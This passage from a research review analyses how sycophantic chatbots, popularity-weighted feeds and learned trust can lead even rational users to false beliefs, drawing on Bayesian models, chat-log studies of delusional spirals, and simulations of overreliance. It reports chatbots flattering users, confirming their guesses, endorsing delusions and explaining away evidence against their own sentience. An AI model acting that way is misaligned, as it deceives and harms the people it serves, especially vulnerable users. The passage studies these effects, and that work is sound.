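She may also be unable to tell flattery from truth. Suppose she always says that the tablets work and the bot agrees 80% of the time. She would see this rate both if the tablets worked and s were 1/2, and if they didn't work and s were 2/3. She couldn't tell these cases apart however many times she repeated the statement. She could do so by saying the opposite, because the bot would then agree 70% of the time in the first case and 87% in the second. But she says the opposite less often as she becomes surer that the tablets work.

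A sycophantic bot supports the tablets more often when Lena does, but this sign is weaker if the bot selects true results instead of inventing them. If the tablets don't work and s is 0.5, a bot that invents results supports them 70% of the time when she says they work and 20% of the time when she says they don't, a gap of 50 percentage points. For a truthful bot, the figures are 52% and 28%, a gap of 24 points. Chandra and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their result but don't give these numbers.

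All of this is consistent with the ceiling on confident error for people who reason correctly. The ceiling applies to the warned user because her model of the bot is right, but it limits only her average risk over all the values of s that she thought possible. Her risk with a bot at one particular value of s can exceed the ceiling.

Real users who notice sycophancy don't necessarily discount it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 1.3% of the discussions of ChatGPT described losing trust because of sycophancy, while about 10% expressed positive feelings about it.

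### Misled by true examples

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, study a subtler bot, which replies with the kind of evidence one would expect if the user's stated view were correct. They prove that such replies make each person more certain without changing the average belief of the population.

Suppose Lena is 60% sure that the tablets work. When she says they do, this bot supports them 60% of the time, and when she says they don't, 40% of the time. Overall, 52% of replies support them. A supporting reply raises her confidence to 69% and an opposing one lowers it to 50%, and the average of the two, weighted by how often they occur, is still 60%. Over many rounds, though, 60% of users like her would become certain that the tablets work and the other 40% certain that they don't, whether or not the tablets actually work. She also has no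 reason to be suspicious, because someone with her beliefs would expect 52% of an honest bot's replies to support the tablets too.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people first guess a narrower rule in such puzzles, such as that the numbers go up by two. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence and saw another example.

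| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| at random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| to confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| no instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The bot designed to confirm guesses used only examples that fitted the true rule, so it misled people without telling them anything false. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect, although nobody had told it to agree. The evidence is stronger for the effect on confidence than for the effect on discovering the rule. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting bots could have been due to chance, and the comparison between the ordinary chatbot and random examples was exploratory. More people also dropped out before giving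 a final rating when they saw random examples. Three rounds of a number puzzle are also very different from months of talking about one's own health.

### Getting out

In Chandra and colleagues' model, confirmations pile up without limit. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, assume instead that a user drifts back towards her original view when she stops talking to the bot. In the simplest case, where she has no initial leaning, her log-odds H change at the rate

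aH − 2r sinh H

The first term is the feedback, and its strength a is the bot's tendency to echo her multiplied by her liking for flattery. The second term is the pull back to indecision, and r sets its strength. The function sinh H is close to H when H is small but grows exponentially when H is large.

If a is below 2r, the pull returns her to even odds. If a is above 2r, even the smallest leaning grows until the two terms balance. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, she settles at about 90% confidence in one view or the other, and either belief is then self-sustaining. Because a is a product, halving her liking for flattery helps as much as halving the bot's echo.

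Outside evidence can reverse the false belief, but only if it is strong enough. With the same values, it has to push H down at a steady rate of more than about 0.9. A weaker push makes her less sure, but her confidence returns to 90% when it stops. A stronger push leads her to disbelieve the claim, and the feedback then maintains her disbelief after the evidence stops. Ghosh and colleagues don't estimate a or r from real users, so the model can show how evidence might reverse a false belief but not how much a particular person would need.

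They also propose testing for sycophancy by starting several separate conversations from a position of doubt, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in others. If the bot's evidence shifts to match the user's leaning, the bot is probably sycophantic. Lena hardly ever runs this experiment when she is nearly certain.

The sycophancy rate may also change. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which a bot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, and this speeds up the spiral. In Lena's case, s could then start at 0.1 and rise past the threshold during the conversation.

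The most direct remedy is to lower s, as Chandra and colleagues recommend, but a good adviser should sometimes change its answer because of what a user says. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as giving a user's beliefs more weight than they deserve as evidence. A bot that gave them no weight would agree with fewer falsehoods but would also ignore valid corrections. According to the paper, nobody has yet found a way to reduce sycophancy without making the bot less responsive to valid corrections.

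### What real conversations look like

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had developed delusional beliefs. Some thought they had made revolutionary discoveries in physics or mathematics, and others thought they had awakened a conscious machine. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. The chatbots also sometimes dismissed contrary evidence. When one user brought up articles and acquaintances' opinions that cast doubt on the chatbot's sentience, the chatbot explained them away.

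These logs can't show how common such spirals are, or how many people get just as much flattery without coming to harm, because the participants had all reported psychological harm from chatbots, many came from a support group for such people, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. Two of the 19 people also supplied almost half of the messages. The 70% figure includes replies that only summarize what the user said, so it isn't an estimate of s. A language model did the labelling, and on a test set it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

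There is some independent evidence that the events happened. Journalists had investigated several of the cases. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through such spirals for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, and Moore and colleagues report that what the participants said in the interviews matched their logs.

It is harder to establish whether the chatbots contributed to the delusions or just went along with them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a statistical model to logs from the same group of users. The model uses earlier delusional messages to predict whether each new message will endorse a delusion, and lets the influence of each earlier message fade over time. A version in which the chatbot influences the user fitted significantly better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot.

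With so many messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant, and including it improved the model's fit (log-likelihood) by only about 1%. An experiment would be better evidence, but deliberately encouraging delusions would be unethical. Without an experiment, something outside the conversation, such as a worsening illness or a sleepless week, could be driving what both the user and the chatbot say.

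The most surprising result was that the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages roughly tripled, on average, the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. The chatbot's delusional messages multiplied the user's odds of endorsing one by about 1.5, and the user's multiplied the chatbot's odds by about 1.3. A delusional message from a user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but it faded within a turn or two.

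If this is right, Chandra and colleagues' model leaves out an important part of the loop. Their bot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so if Lena began to doubt the tablets, it would start confirming her doubts. A bot that stays consistent with its earlier replies would keep defending the tablets, so a passing doubt would be much less likely to change her mind.

Newer models seem to behave better in such conversations, though not reliably. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 users to various models and scored their replies. In the original conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, 86% of the replies had shown delusional behaviour, compared with 16% of GPT-5.4's replies. Part of that drop arose because the researchers had picked the excerpts for being harmful. When they replayed the excerpts to GPT-4o, its rate was only 50%, so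 the fairer comparison is between 50% and 16%. One version of Grok, however, still scored about 70%. Longer histories also increased the risk, as an extra 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how delusional those messages were.

The replays can't measure the feedback itself, because the user's next message always came from the original log, whatever the new model had replied. They also used the developers' programming interfaces, where *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that chatbots behave quite differently than in the public apps. In ChatGPT's own chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, but even the updated models did so to a substantial degree.

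## Algorithms that amplify popular claims to fully rational readers

Even a chatbot user who has been warned about flattery can come to believe something false, because she doesn't know how often the bot flatters her. In Dasaratha and He's model, by contrast, readers know exactly how a platform chooses what to show them, and the platform treats true and false stories alike. They can still end up believing something false, depending on how much weight the platform gives to popularity.

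### One trip round the feed

Suppose people on a neighbourhood app want to know whether heat pumps lower heating bills in old houses. Heat pumps do lower them, but weather and fuel prices also affect bills, so a household's own bills point to the right answer only 55% of the time. Residents arrive one at a time. Each sees six earlier stories about people's bills, shares three, and posts a story about their own. They want to share stories that point to the right answer. A new story starts with a popularity score of 1 and gains a point each time somebody shares it.

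The virality weight v determines how the platform fills each of the six places. With probability v, it picks a story with a chance proportional to the story's popularity. Otherwise, it picks one at random from all the stories. Residents know v but don't see popularity scores or dates, and they don't know how many people came before them.

Unless v is too high, a resident does best to share stories from whichever side has more stories in their feed, using their own bills to break a tie. A popular story is better evidence than a random one, because earlier residents chose to share it after seeing evidence of their own.

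Now suppose that, through bad luck, correct stories have only 30% of all popularity, and v is 0.6. Each story in the feed is then correct with probability 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.55, or 40%. A resident who sees six such stories shares three correct ones with probability 33% and otherwise shares three wrong ones. The resident's own story is correct 55% of the time. On average, the share of new popularity that goes to correct stories is therefore

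(0.55 + 3 × 0.33) / 4 = 39%

This is more than 30%, so the share of correct stories increases. The following table shows the results of the same calculation for other starting points and values of v.

| Correct stories' current share of popularity | Their share of new popularity, v = 0.6 | v = 0.88 | v = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 16% | 15% |
| 20% | 31% | 21% | 19% |
| 30% | 39% | 30% | 28% |
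| 40% | 47% | 41% | 39% |
| 50% | 55% | 53% | 53% |
| 60% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| 70% | 71% | 75% | 77% |
| 80% | 77% | 83% | 84% |
| 90% | 82% | 87% | 88% |

A steady state is a level at which the correct stories' share can settle as residents keep arriving, because their share of new popularity equals their current share. With v = 0.6, the only steady state is 73%. The share rises when it is below 73% and falls when it is above, so it ends up there wherever it starts.

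More weight on popularity helps up to a point, because a feed of popular stories lets each resident benefit from many other people's evidence. The correct stories settle at 59% of popularity when v = 0 and at 86% when v is just under 0.88.

### Why the change is a jump

At v = 0.88, a second steady state has appeared at about 30%. Dasaratha and He call such a state misleading, because most of the stories in people's feeds are wrong. Residents who see these stories conclude, reasonably, that heat pumps don't save money. They then share more wrong stories, which the platform shows to the next residents.

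The misleading state must appear at a distance from the good one, rather than splitting off from it gradually. When correct stories have half of all popularity, they always get more than half of the new popularity, because residents' own stories are right more often than not. A population at 50% therefore always improves. As v rises, the shares of new popularity in the upper rows of the table fall, until one of them just matches the current share. This first happens at a current share of about 30%, far below the good state. The critical weight is the value of v at which it happens, about 0.878 in this example.

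Dasaratha and He prove that, at exactly the critical weight, a population has a positive probability of approaching 30% from below and never crossing it, even though a population slightly above 30% would drift upwards. Chance may not carry the population across because each new resident changes the percentage by less than the one before, and the random fluctuations shrink faster than the remaining distance to 30%.

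In the simulations, the damage is large as soon as the weight passes its critical value. Just below that value, correct stories always end up with 86% of popularity. At v = 0.88, about 32% of populations settle in the misleading state, and the average share for correct stories falls to 67%.

Residents know about this danger and allow for it. Just below the critical weight, someone whose feed is split four to two is 95% sure that the majority is right. At v = 0.88, the same split justifies only 61% confidence. That is still better than the 55% they would get from their own bills, so they keep following the feed even when their bills disagree with it. In the misleading state, the average resident who has looked at the feed gives the truth a probability of about 37%.

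At higher values of v, readers may do better to rely more on their own evidence. In simulations with ten stories per feed, the critical weight is 0.72. As v rises from 0.76 to 0.92, readers increasingly follow their own evidence when the feed is split six to four. This raises the correct stories' average share of popularity from 67% to 73%, which is still lower than the 87% just below the critical weight.

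### Stuck below the threshold

Below the critical weight, the theorem says that every population reaches the good state, but it doesn't say how soon. Suppose that after 1,000 residents the correct stories have only 20% of popularity. Ignoring chance fluctuations, the model's equations imply that with v = 0.6 their share would reach 50% after about 56,000 residents. With v = 0.85, it would take trillions. A real platform could therefore be stuck for good at a weight that the theorem counts as safe. (Dasaratha and He don't report these waiting times, or the ones below.)

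The delay comes from accumulated popularity. Each resident adds four points to a growing total, so recovery depends on how many times the total multiplies.

This also makes a misleading state much harder to break than an ordinary cascade, which Bikhchandani and colleagues describe as having only "precarious stability". Suppose 10,000 residents have used the app with v = 0.96, and correct stories have settled at 18% of popularity. Correct stories must reach 42% before the feedback starts to work in their favour. Even if every new resident knew the truth and shared every correct story in their feed, this would take about 14,000 more residents. If 100,000 residents had already used the app, it would take about 140,000 more.

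Throughout, the app holds enough evidence to settle the question. Around 55% of the posted stories are correct, so anyone who counted each story once, regardless of popularity, would get the right answer. Unlike in a cascade, people still post their private evidence, but few others see it.

### Random first, popular later

The platform could use that evidence to get out of the misleading state. If it set v to 0 after the first 10,000 residents, the correct stories would pass 42% after about 14,000 more, as quickly as if everybody had learned the truth. It could then start favouring popular stories again.

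It would be better to do this from the beginning. Dasaratha and He propose showing random stories to a fixed number of early readers, then switching to v = 1. In the heat pump example, the first stage brings the correct stories' share of popularity close to 59%. With v = 1, the feedback favours correct stories once their share exceeds about 44%, so after the switch it usually climbs to 88%. No constant v can produce a better steady state. With enough early readers, the probability of reaching this state can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

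The first stage may not need to be long. By a rough calculation from the model's equations, the population would end up in the misleading state about 10% of the time if the switch came after 100 residents, and less than 1% of the time if it came after 400. In the simulations with v = 1 from the start, it ended up there 35% of the time.

Like Banerjee's proposal to hide the first few choices, this makes early users worse off to benefit later ones. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) describes a similar scheme for cascades, in which the first few people must follow their private signals. The best number of these "guinea pigs" grows only with the logarithm of the population, so a million people would need about twice as many as a thousand. An AI aggregator that updates slowly gets a similar benefit from people's original opinions.

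The platform has to detect when a question is new, though it doesn't have to judge which stories are true. It also needs early readers who have evidence of their own. If the first 400 residents merely repeated a rumour, showing their stories at random would not help.

Reddit adopted a rule in 2009 that looks similar but works differently. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes Reddit's explanation that a comment with one upvote and no downvotes stays near the bottom because "there's not very much data". A comment with ten upvotes and one downvote may rank above one with 40 and 20. The rule sensibly corrects for small samples, but it treats votes as independent evidence. It also gives new comments less exposure, whereas the remedy for misleading states is to give new comments an equal chance.

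### How real feeds differ

No real platform has a single number v. X ranks posts by predicted reactions, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026). Its algorithm estimates the probability that a user will reply to, repost or like a post, among other reactions, and takes a weighted sum of these probabilities. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In the weights X published in August 2026, the weight for a reply was down to 5.

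Changing such weights isn't the same as lowering v, since a post still rises by attracting reactions. In Li and Gao's simulation of X's 2023 algorithm, new weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of posts linking to low-credibility sites, and sometimes increased it. It worked better to hold posts back until the algorithm predicted enough replies and quotes. But Li and Gao were studying a different problem, because low-credibility posts on X get more of their engagement from quick reactions such as likes, whereas false stories in Dasaratha and He's model can take over without any special appeal.

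People on real platforms also see the scores. In an experiment described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor voted at random on thousands of comments on a social news site, and those votes changed how later users judged the comments. In the model, popularity affects only which stories people see, so the model leaves out this second way that a story's early luck can affect later readers.

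Feeds that amplify popular stories may also be easy to manipulate. In *Learning from Viral Content*, an earlier version of the paper, Dasaratha and He (2024) found that platforms showing more viral content can be very sensitive to attackers who plant stories, while those showing less are resistant.

### An adviser that reports what most people say

Reddit Answers, an AI search tool, replies to questions by summarising Reddit users' comments. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) sent it 10,000 questions three times each and compared the comments it used with others in the same discussions. The typical comment it used had a higher score than 91% of the comments in its discussion and appeared 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Popular comments may be better answers, so the study tested how sensitive the preference for them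 was to unmeasured relevance, and the preference held up.

Such a tool could act as the feed if people then voted and posted according to its answers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) provides evidence for part of this. People who saw AI summaries on four debated topics reported attitudes closer to the summary's position than people who saw none. The audit of Reddit Answers doesn't show whether its users vote differently afterwards, so nobody knows whether the feedback loop is complete.

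If it does, an adviser that reads more could make a misleading state easier to reach. In Dasaratha and He's simulations, the critical weight falls from 0.88 with six stories per feed to 0.78 with eight and 0.72 with ten. Even when most popular stories are wrong, a small sample sometimes has a correct majority by chance, which can help true stories become popular again. An adviser that read thousands of stories and reported the majority view would almost never draw such a sample. If users still shared three stories each and followed the adviser, the critical weight would be only about 0.12 under the model's equations.

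The comparison fails for an adviser that learns opinions instead of looking them up. The platform in this model has no belief and assigns no trust to anyone, so it has no counterpart to the threshold for mutual trust in Qiu and colleagues' model. It carries forward only the stories and their popularity scores, and its owner can stop using the scores at any time. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, by contrast, once people have absorbed the aggregator's output, nobody can recover the original reports by changing a ranking rule alone.

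An adviser can also contaminate the evidence. A random selection of stories is trustworthy in the model because every story is a first-hand report. If residents asked an AI about heat pumps and posted its answer as their own experience, random stories would repeat the popular view too, and random selection would be a less effective remedy. A platform would then have to tell first-hand reports from repeated ones, which AI summaries make harder. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the comments that Reddit Answers quoted, but only 0.06% of the text in its answers.

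## When trust in the AI is itself learned

The pilots in the strait never asked whether their assistant deserved its trust weight. Even where Qiu and colleagues let trust change slowly, it doesn't depend on how good the AI's reports turn out to be. Real users do revise their trust, and they could stop listening to an adviser that keeps getting things wrong, but only once they find out that it was wrong.

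### One disagreement

Ivo is 80% sure that coffee grounds keep slugs off his lettuces. He asks an AI he hasn't used before. He thinks there is a 50% chance that it is right 90% of the time and a 50% chance that it is right only half the time. It tells him that the grounds don't work.

An accurate AI would say this 10% of the time if the grounds work and 90% of the time if they don't. Ivo therefore expects an accurate AI to contradict him with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, while a coin toss would contradict him with probability 0.50. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this AI is the accurate kind falls from 0.50 to

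0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) = 0.34

His belief in coffee grounds falls only to 63%. It would have fallen to 31% if he had known that the AI was accurate. If the AI had agreed with him, his trust in it would have risen to 0.60 and his belief to 90%.

The change in trust carries over to other questions. On a subject where Ivo has no opinion, the AI's answer would now make him 64% sure. If it had agreed with him about the slugs, its answer would make him 74% sure.

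Ivo has reasoned correctly, and more answers could still change his belief. If the AI told him five times that the grounds don't work, and its errors were independent, his belief would fall to 17% and his trust would recover to 0.79, because an AI that answered by coin flip would rarely give the same answer five times in a row. In practice, he may not ask again after the first answer, and asking the same chatbot the same question five times won't give him five independent answers.

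### Marking the AI against one's own answers

Ivo judged the AI by whether it agreed with him. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this belief-based updating. The alternative is outcome-based updating, in which people compare a source's reports with what happened, as when doctors compare pregnancy tests with later births.

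Belief-based updating works badly for people who overrate their own judgement. Suppose Ivo thinks he is right about gardening 80% of the time but is actually right 60% of the time. An AI that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to his, will agree with him on 58% of questions. From that rate he would conclude that the AI is right only 63% of the time. He would expect even an infallible AI to agree with him just 80% of the time, so a chatbot that always agrees with him would seem more reliable than an infallible one.

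*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2021) models people who learn how accurate their sources are. Small biases in people's own reasoning can lead to large differences in which sources they trust, and can make them overconfident in that reasoning. People who see diverse sources can disagree about as much as people who see only sources from their own side.

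Experiments with chatbots suggest that people need to see outcomes to learn whether to trust an AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, in the fifth they followed a model that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right.

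The questions were hard enough to make belief-based updating almost useless. In a preliminary test, students got 47% of them right. Someone with that success rate would agree with an adviser that is always right on 47% of questions and with one that is always wrong on 53%. Unlike Ivo, who started out neutral, participants relied heavily on the model from the first conversations. Their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

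### When belief and trust feed each other

Ivo thought that the AI might be useless, but not that it might be wrong more often than right. The simulated people in Laputa, a computer simulation by Staffan Angere and the philosopher Erik Olsson, allow for both possibilities. *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (Olsson 2013) describes the simulation.

Let b be the listener's belief in a claim and t the reliability they expect from the source. A report that the claim is true changes the belief to

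bt / (bt + (1 − b)(1 − t))

The listener also gives some weight to every possible reliability x from 0 to 1, and t is the average. The same report multiplies the weight on x by

(bx + (1 − b)(1 − x)) / (bt + (1 − b)(1 − t))

These two rules produce four kinds of reaction. "Trusted" here means that t is above one half.

| | Report agrees with the listener | Report disagrees with the listener |
|---|---|---|
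| Trusted source | belief strengthens, trust rises | belief weakens, trust falls |
| Distrusted source | belief weakens, trust rises | belief strengthens, trust falls |

In the bottom right corner, contradiction makes people surer of what they already believed. In the top left, agreement raises both belief and trust, which makes the next agreement more persuasive. Olsson simulated 1,000 groups whose members leaned slightly towards a claim and trusted one another. They only talked and gathered no new evidence, yet after ten rounds virtually everyone was almost certain of the claim. In a similar simulation with two people, their trust in each other rose along with their confidence.

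Olsson interprets the messages as arguments that nobody has made before, to avoid counting repeated opinions as evidence. This only partly helps because, as Olsson acknowledges, the members go on treating each message as independent even as their beliefs come to depend on one another.

In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, Olsson (2020) gives an example of two people whose beliefs move apart after they hear the same source. Mary is 75% sure of a claim and John is 25% sure. Both think the source is about as accurate as a coin toss, but might be somewhat better or, just as probably, somewhat worse. The source repeatedly says that the claim is true. The first report doesn't change either person's belief in the claim, but it raises Mary's trust in the source and lowers John's. After that, Mary treats each report as evidence for the claim and John treats it as evidence against. After 20 rounds, Mary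 is almost certain that the claim is true and John is almost certain that it is false.

Olsson argues that such polarization can be rational. In this example, though, Bayes' rule gives a different result if Mary applies it to all the reports together. A run of such reports is as probable when the claim is true and the source's reliability is x as when the claim is false and its reliability is 1 − x. Mary and John consider x and 1 − x equally likely, so their beliefs should stay at 75% and 25%, however many reports they receive.

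Laputa gets a different answer because it stores belief and trust separately after each report. Mary trusts the source more only because it reported a claim she already believed. She then believes the claim more because she trusts the source more, so she counts her own opinion twice. Von Sydow and colleagues suggest that people in this model may be only "naive" Bayesians, partly because they apply the rule one report at a time.

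People who reason correctly can still move apart if they start with different views of a source's reliability. In another of Olsson's cases, John expects a reliability of 0.46 and Mary expects 0.54. A single report that the claim is true lowers John's confidence in it from 25% to 22% and raises Mary's from 75% to 78%. Groups in Laputa split even when the program holds trust fixed, and Olsson attributes this to the possibility that a source is systematically wrong. They split faster when the program updates trust.

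Updating trust can also help for a while. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 people whose own evidence was right 66% of the time. On average, groups that updated their trust approached the truth sooner than groups with fixed trust, but the fixed-trust groups later overtook them. Some of the groups that updated their trust had split into stable camps, each of which could treat the other's reports as evidence for its own view. People who talked to nobody and kept their trust fixed learned much more slowly, but they were certain to reach the truth eventually.

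### When endless evidence isn't enough

Correct reasoning and unlimited evidence don't guarantee agreement if people are unsure what the evidence means. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, consider two people who see the same endless series of reports. If both are certain that the reports are right more often than not, they will learn the truth and agree, even if they don't know exactly how reliable the reports are. If they think that any level of reliability is possible, including levels worse than chance, they will almost surely never agree completely.

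Suppose Ivo is 90% sure that an AI is right nine times in ten about slugs, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it has absorbed a popular myth and is wrong nine times in ten. It gives him an endless series of fresh answers, and 90% of them say that coffee grounds don't work. He can explain this in two ways. Either the grounds don't work and the AI is good, or they do work and the AI is bad. The odds of the second explanation against the first are

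(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.18

Ivo therefore ends up 31% sure that coffee grounds deter slugs, and thinks the AI is probably good. A neighbour who started with the same view of the AI but was 95% sure of the coffee grounds ends up 68% sure of them, and thinks the AI is probably bad. Another million answers would change neither person's views, because a good AI would give the same answers if the grounds don't work as a bad AI would if they do. Counting slugs for a night on lettuces with and without coffee grounds could settle the matter.

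Ivo's 10% doubt is substantial, but Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016) that even a tiny doubt can keep two people from agreeing. Suppose one person starts out one-third sure of a claim and another two-thirds sure. The first expects the reports to be right almost exactly 80% of the time, and the second almost exactly 82%. Each also allows a very small chance that the reports are meaningless. If 80% of a very long series of reports support the claim, the first person becomes almost certain that it is true. The second, who expected 82%, decides that the reports must be meaningless and goes back to being two-thirds sure. Whatever the series looks like, they end up at least about a third apart.

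This would take a very long time, because it takes thousands of reports to tell 80% from 82%. Before then, their beliefs can be close for long periods. The result also depends on the shape of people's doubts. If the probability they give to an unexpected reliability falls off as fast as a bell curve, a tiny doubt leaves only a tiny disagreement. For most users of an AI, Ivo's problem is more serious, because no number of answers can show whether an AI is informed or consistently misled.

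### Learning by checking

A user can avoid that problem by checking some of the answers, but each check takes effort. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who choose, for each of 100 tasks, whether to work alone, accept the AI's answer or check it. People who check learn whether the answer was right, partly right or wrong, and update their trust accordingly. People who accept an answer without checking learn less, and what they learn makes the AI look better than it is.

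Biswas measures overreliance by scoring the AI answers that people accept without checking. A wrong one counts as 1, a partly right one as ½, and every other outcome as 0. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the average is about 0.3 per task.

If people also hear how the AI performed for their colleagues, their average trust in it hardly changes. Biswas tested random networks and networks dominated by a few well-connected people, with people counting a repeated story either once or every time they heard it. Overreliance was 0.30 or 0.31 in all four combinations. Everyone uses the same AI for the same kind of task, so a colleague's stories are more of the same evidence. They slightly lower the trust of people who have had a lucky run and slightly raise the trust of people who have had an unlucky one, so opinions converge around the same average.

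Biswas proves this only for average trust, and the evidence for overreliance comes from the simulation. The average stays exactly the same if people average opinions and everyone's opinion carries the same total weight. Even if a few people have most of the influence, the expected average doesn't change, as long as everyone's experiences come from the same conditions and people's influence is unrelated to whether their experiences were good or bad. The result also depends on people sharing experiences. When they shared their opinions of the AI instead, well-connected sceptics lowered overreliance from 0.299 to 0.272.

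Seeing what colleagues do has a much larger effect. In another version, accepting an unchecked answer becomes more attractive when many of one's contacts did so in the previous round, perhaps because it starts to feel normal. Overreliance then rises to about 0.51 in all four combinations, and the share of choices that people check falls from 29% to less than 1%. This can happen even when people aren't misled about the AI, because they copy one another's habit of not checking regardless of what they think of its answers.

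Real users may already check less than they believe. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, and another 51% said they do so selectively. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded how users interacted with references in chatbots' answers. Engagement was highest with ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering over references and about 12% for clicking on them. The two studies observed different people, and following a reference is only one way to check an answer, so the figures don't prove that the survey participants were exaggerating.

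### Can a population get stuck without checking?

Biswas also analyses a simpler version in which people either accept an answer unchecked or take care. Let u be the share who accept and s the strength of social proof, which is the extra appeal of accepting if everybody else does. The advantage of taking care, after subtracting the cost of checking, is c. Choice decisiveness θ measures how consistently people pick the option that seems better. The population is in a steady state when

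u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c)))

The right-hand side is the share who will accept in the next round if a share u accepted in this one. Plotted against u, it is an S-shaped curve whose steepest slope is θs/4. There can be two stable states only if that slope is greater than 1, so the tipping condition is

θs > 4

The advantage of care must also lie within a certain range, about 0.26 to 0.34 when θ = 10 and s = 0.6. At c = 0.30, either 7% or 93% of people accept unchecked answers, depending on where the population started.

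In this simpler version, a temporary rise in the cost of checking could permanently reduce checking. If the rise pushed c below 0.26, nearly everyone would stop checking. Bringing c back to 0.30 wouldn't restore the habit, because c would have to rise above 0.34 first. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

The full simulation showed no hysteresis. At every strength of social proof, populations that started with high trust in the AI ended up in the same place as those that started with low trust. This held even when Biswas raised θ to 30, which takes θs as high as 18. People in the full simulation differ from one another, and the advantage of taking care changes with the task and with what they have learned, so checking declines gradually as social proof gets stronger instead of stopping all at once. The collapse is also reversible, because the outcome depends on present conditions,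 not on the population's past.

A gradual collapse can still be severe. With s = 0.3 and θ = 10, θs is 3, which is too low for two stable states even in the simpler version. Yet in the full simulation, people checked only 4% of the time.

### Making checks visible

Biswas tried three remedies on that last population, whose overreliance was 0.49. The table shows people's regret and how often they checked. Regret is the average value they lost by not making the best available choice.

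| Change | How often people check | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4% | 0.22 |
| people also see who checked | 100% | 0.07 |
| social proof for unchecked use is 40% weaker | 17% | 0.20 |
| checking costs 75% less | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checks visible starts a cascade in the other direction. Each person who checks makes checking more attractive to their contacts, until everybody does it and overreliance falls to zero. Weakening the social proof lowers overreliance to 0.39. Reducing the effort of checking lowers overreliance the least, because people still see everyone around them accepting answers unchecked.

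This ranking depends heavily on the strengths Biswas chose. In the second row, a person whose contacts all check gets an extra reward of 1.0 for joining in, the same as the reward for a correct answer. Making checking easier saves a person at most 0.15 per task. Biswas reports that a weaker reward for visible checking produces only a partial recovery. The simulation therefore supports the idea that visible checks can spread, but it can't show that a real "checked by a colleague" label would work better than a faster way to check.

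*When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (2026), a study of online discussions about AI agents, proposes an experiment that could test whether popularity discourages checking. It would show people posts that seem more or less popular and vary whether a request for evidence appears early. If popularity does discourage checking, people who see a popular post should be less inclined to look for evidence, and should change their minds less when it arrives late.

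### Giving up on others too soon

People can also be too guarded. Someone who ignores an adviser after a few disagreements will miss what it gets right later. Oukaci and colleagues analyse this danger with a model in which people pay less and less attention to their neighbours over time.

Their example is a committee of two engineers, two economists and two managers who must decide whether a project is viable, technically impossible or too expensive. The engineers' evidence can reveal a technical problem, but it looks the same whether the project is viable or too expensive. The economists' evidence can reveal that the project is too expensive, but it looks the same whether the project is viable or technically impossible. The managers' evidence bears on both problems, but only weakly. If there were no technical problem, an engineer working alone would eventually rule one out, but she would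 remain at 50% between the other two options however much more evidence she collected.

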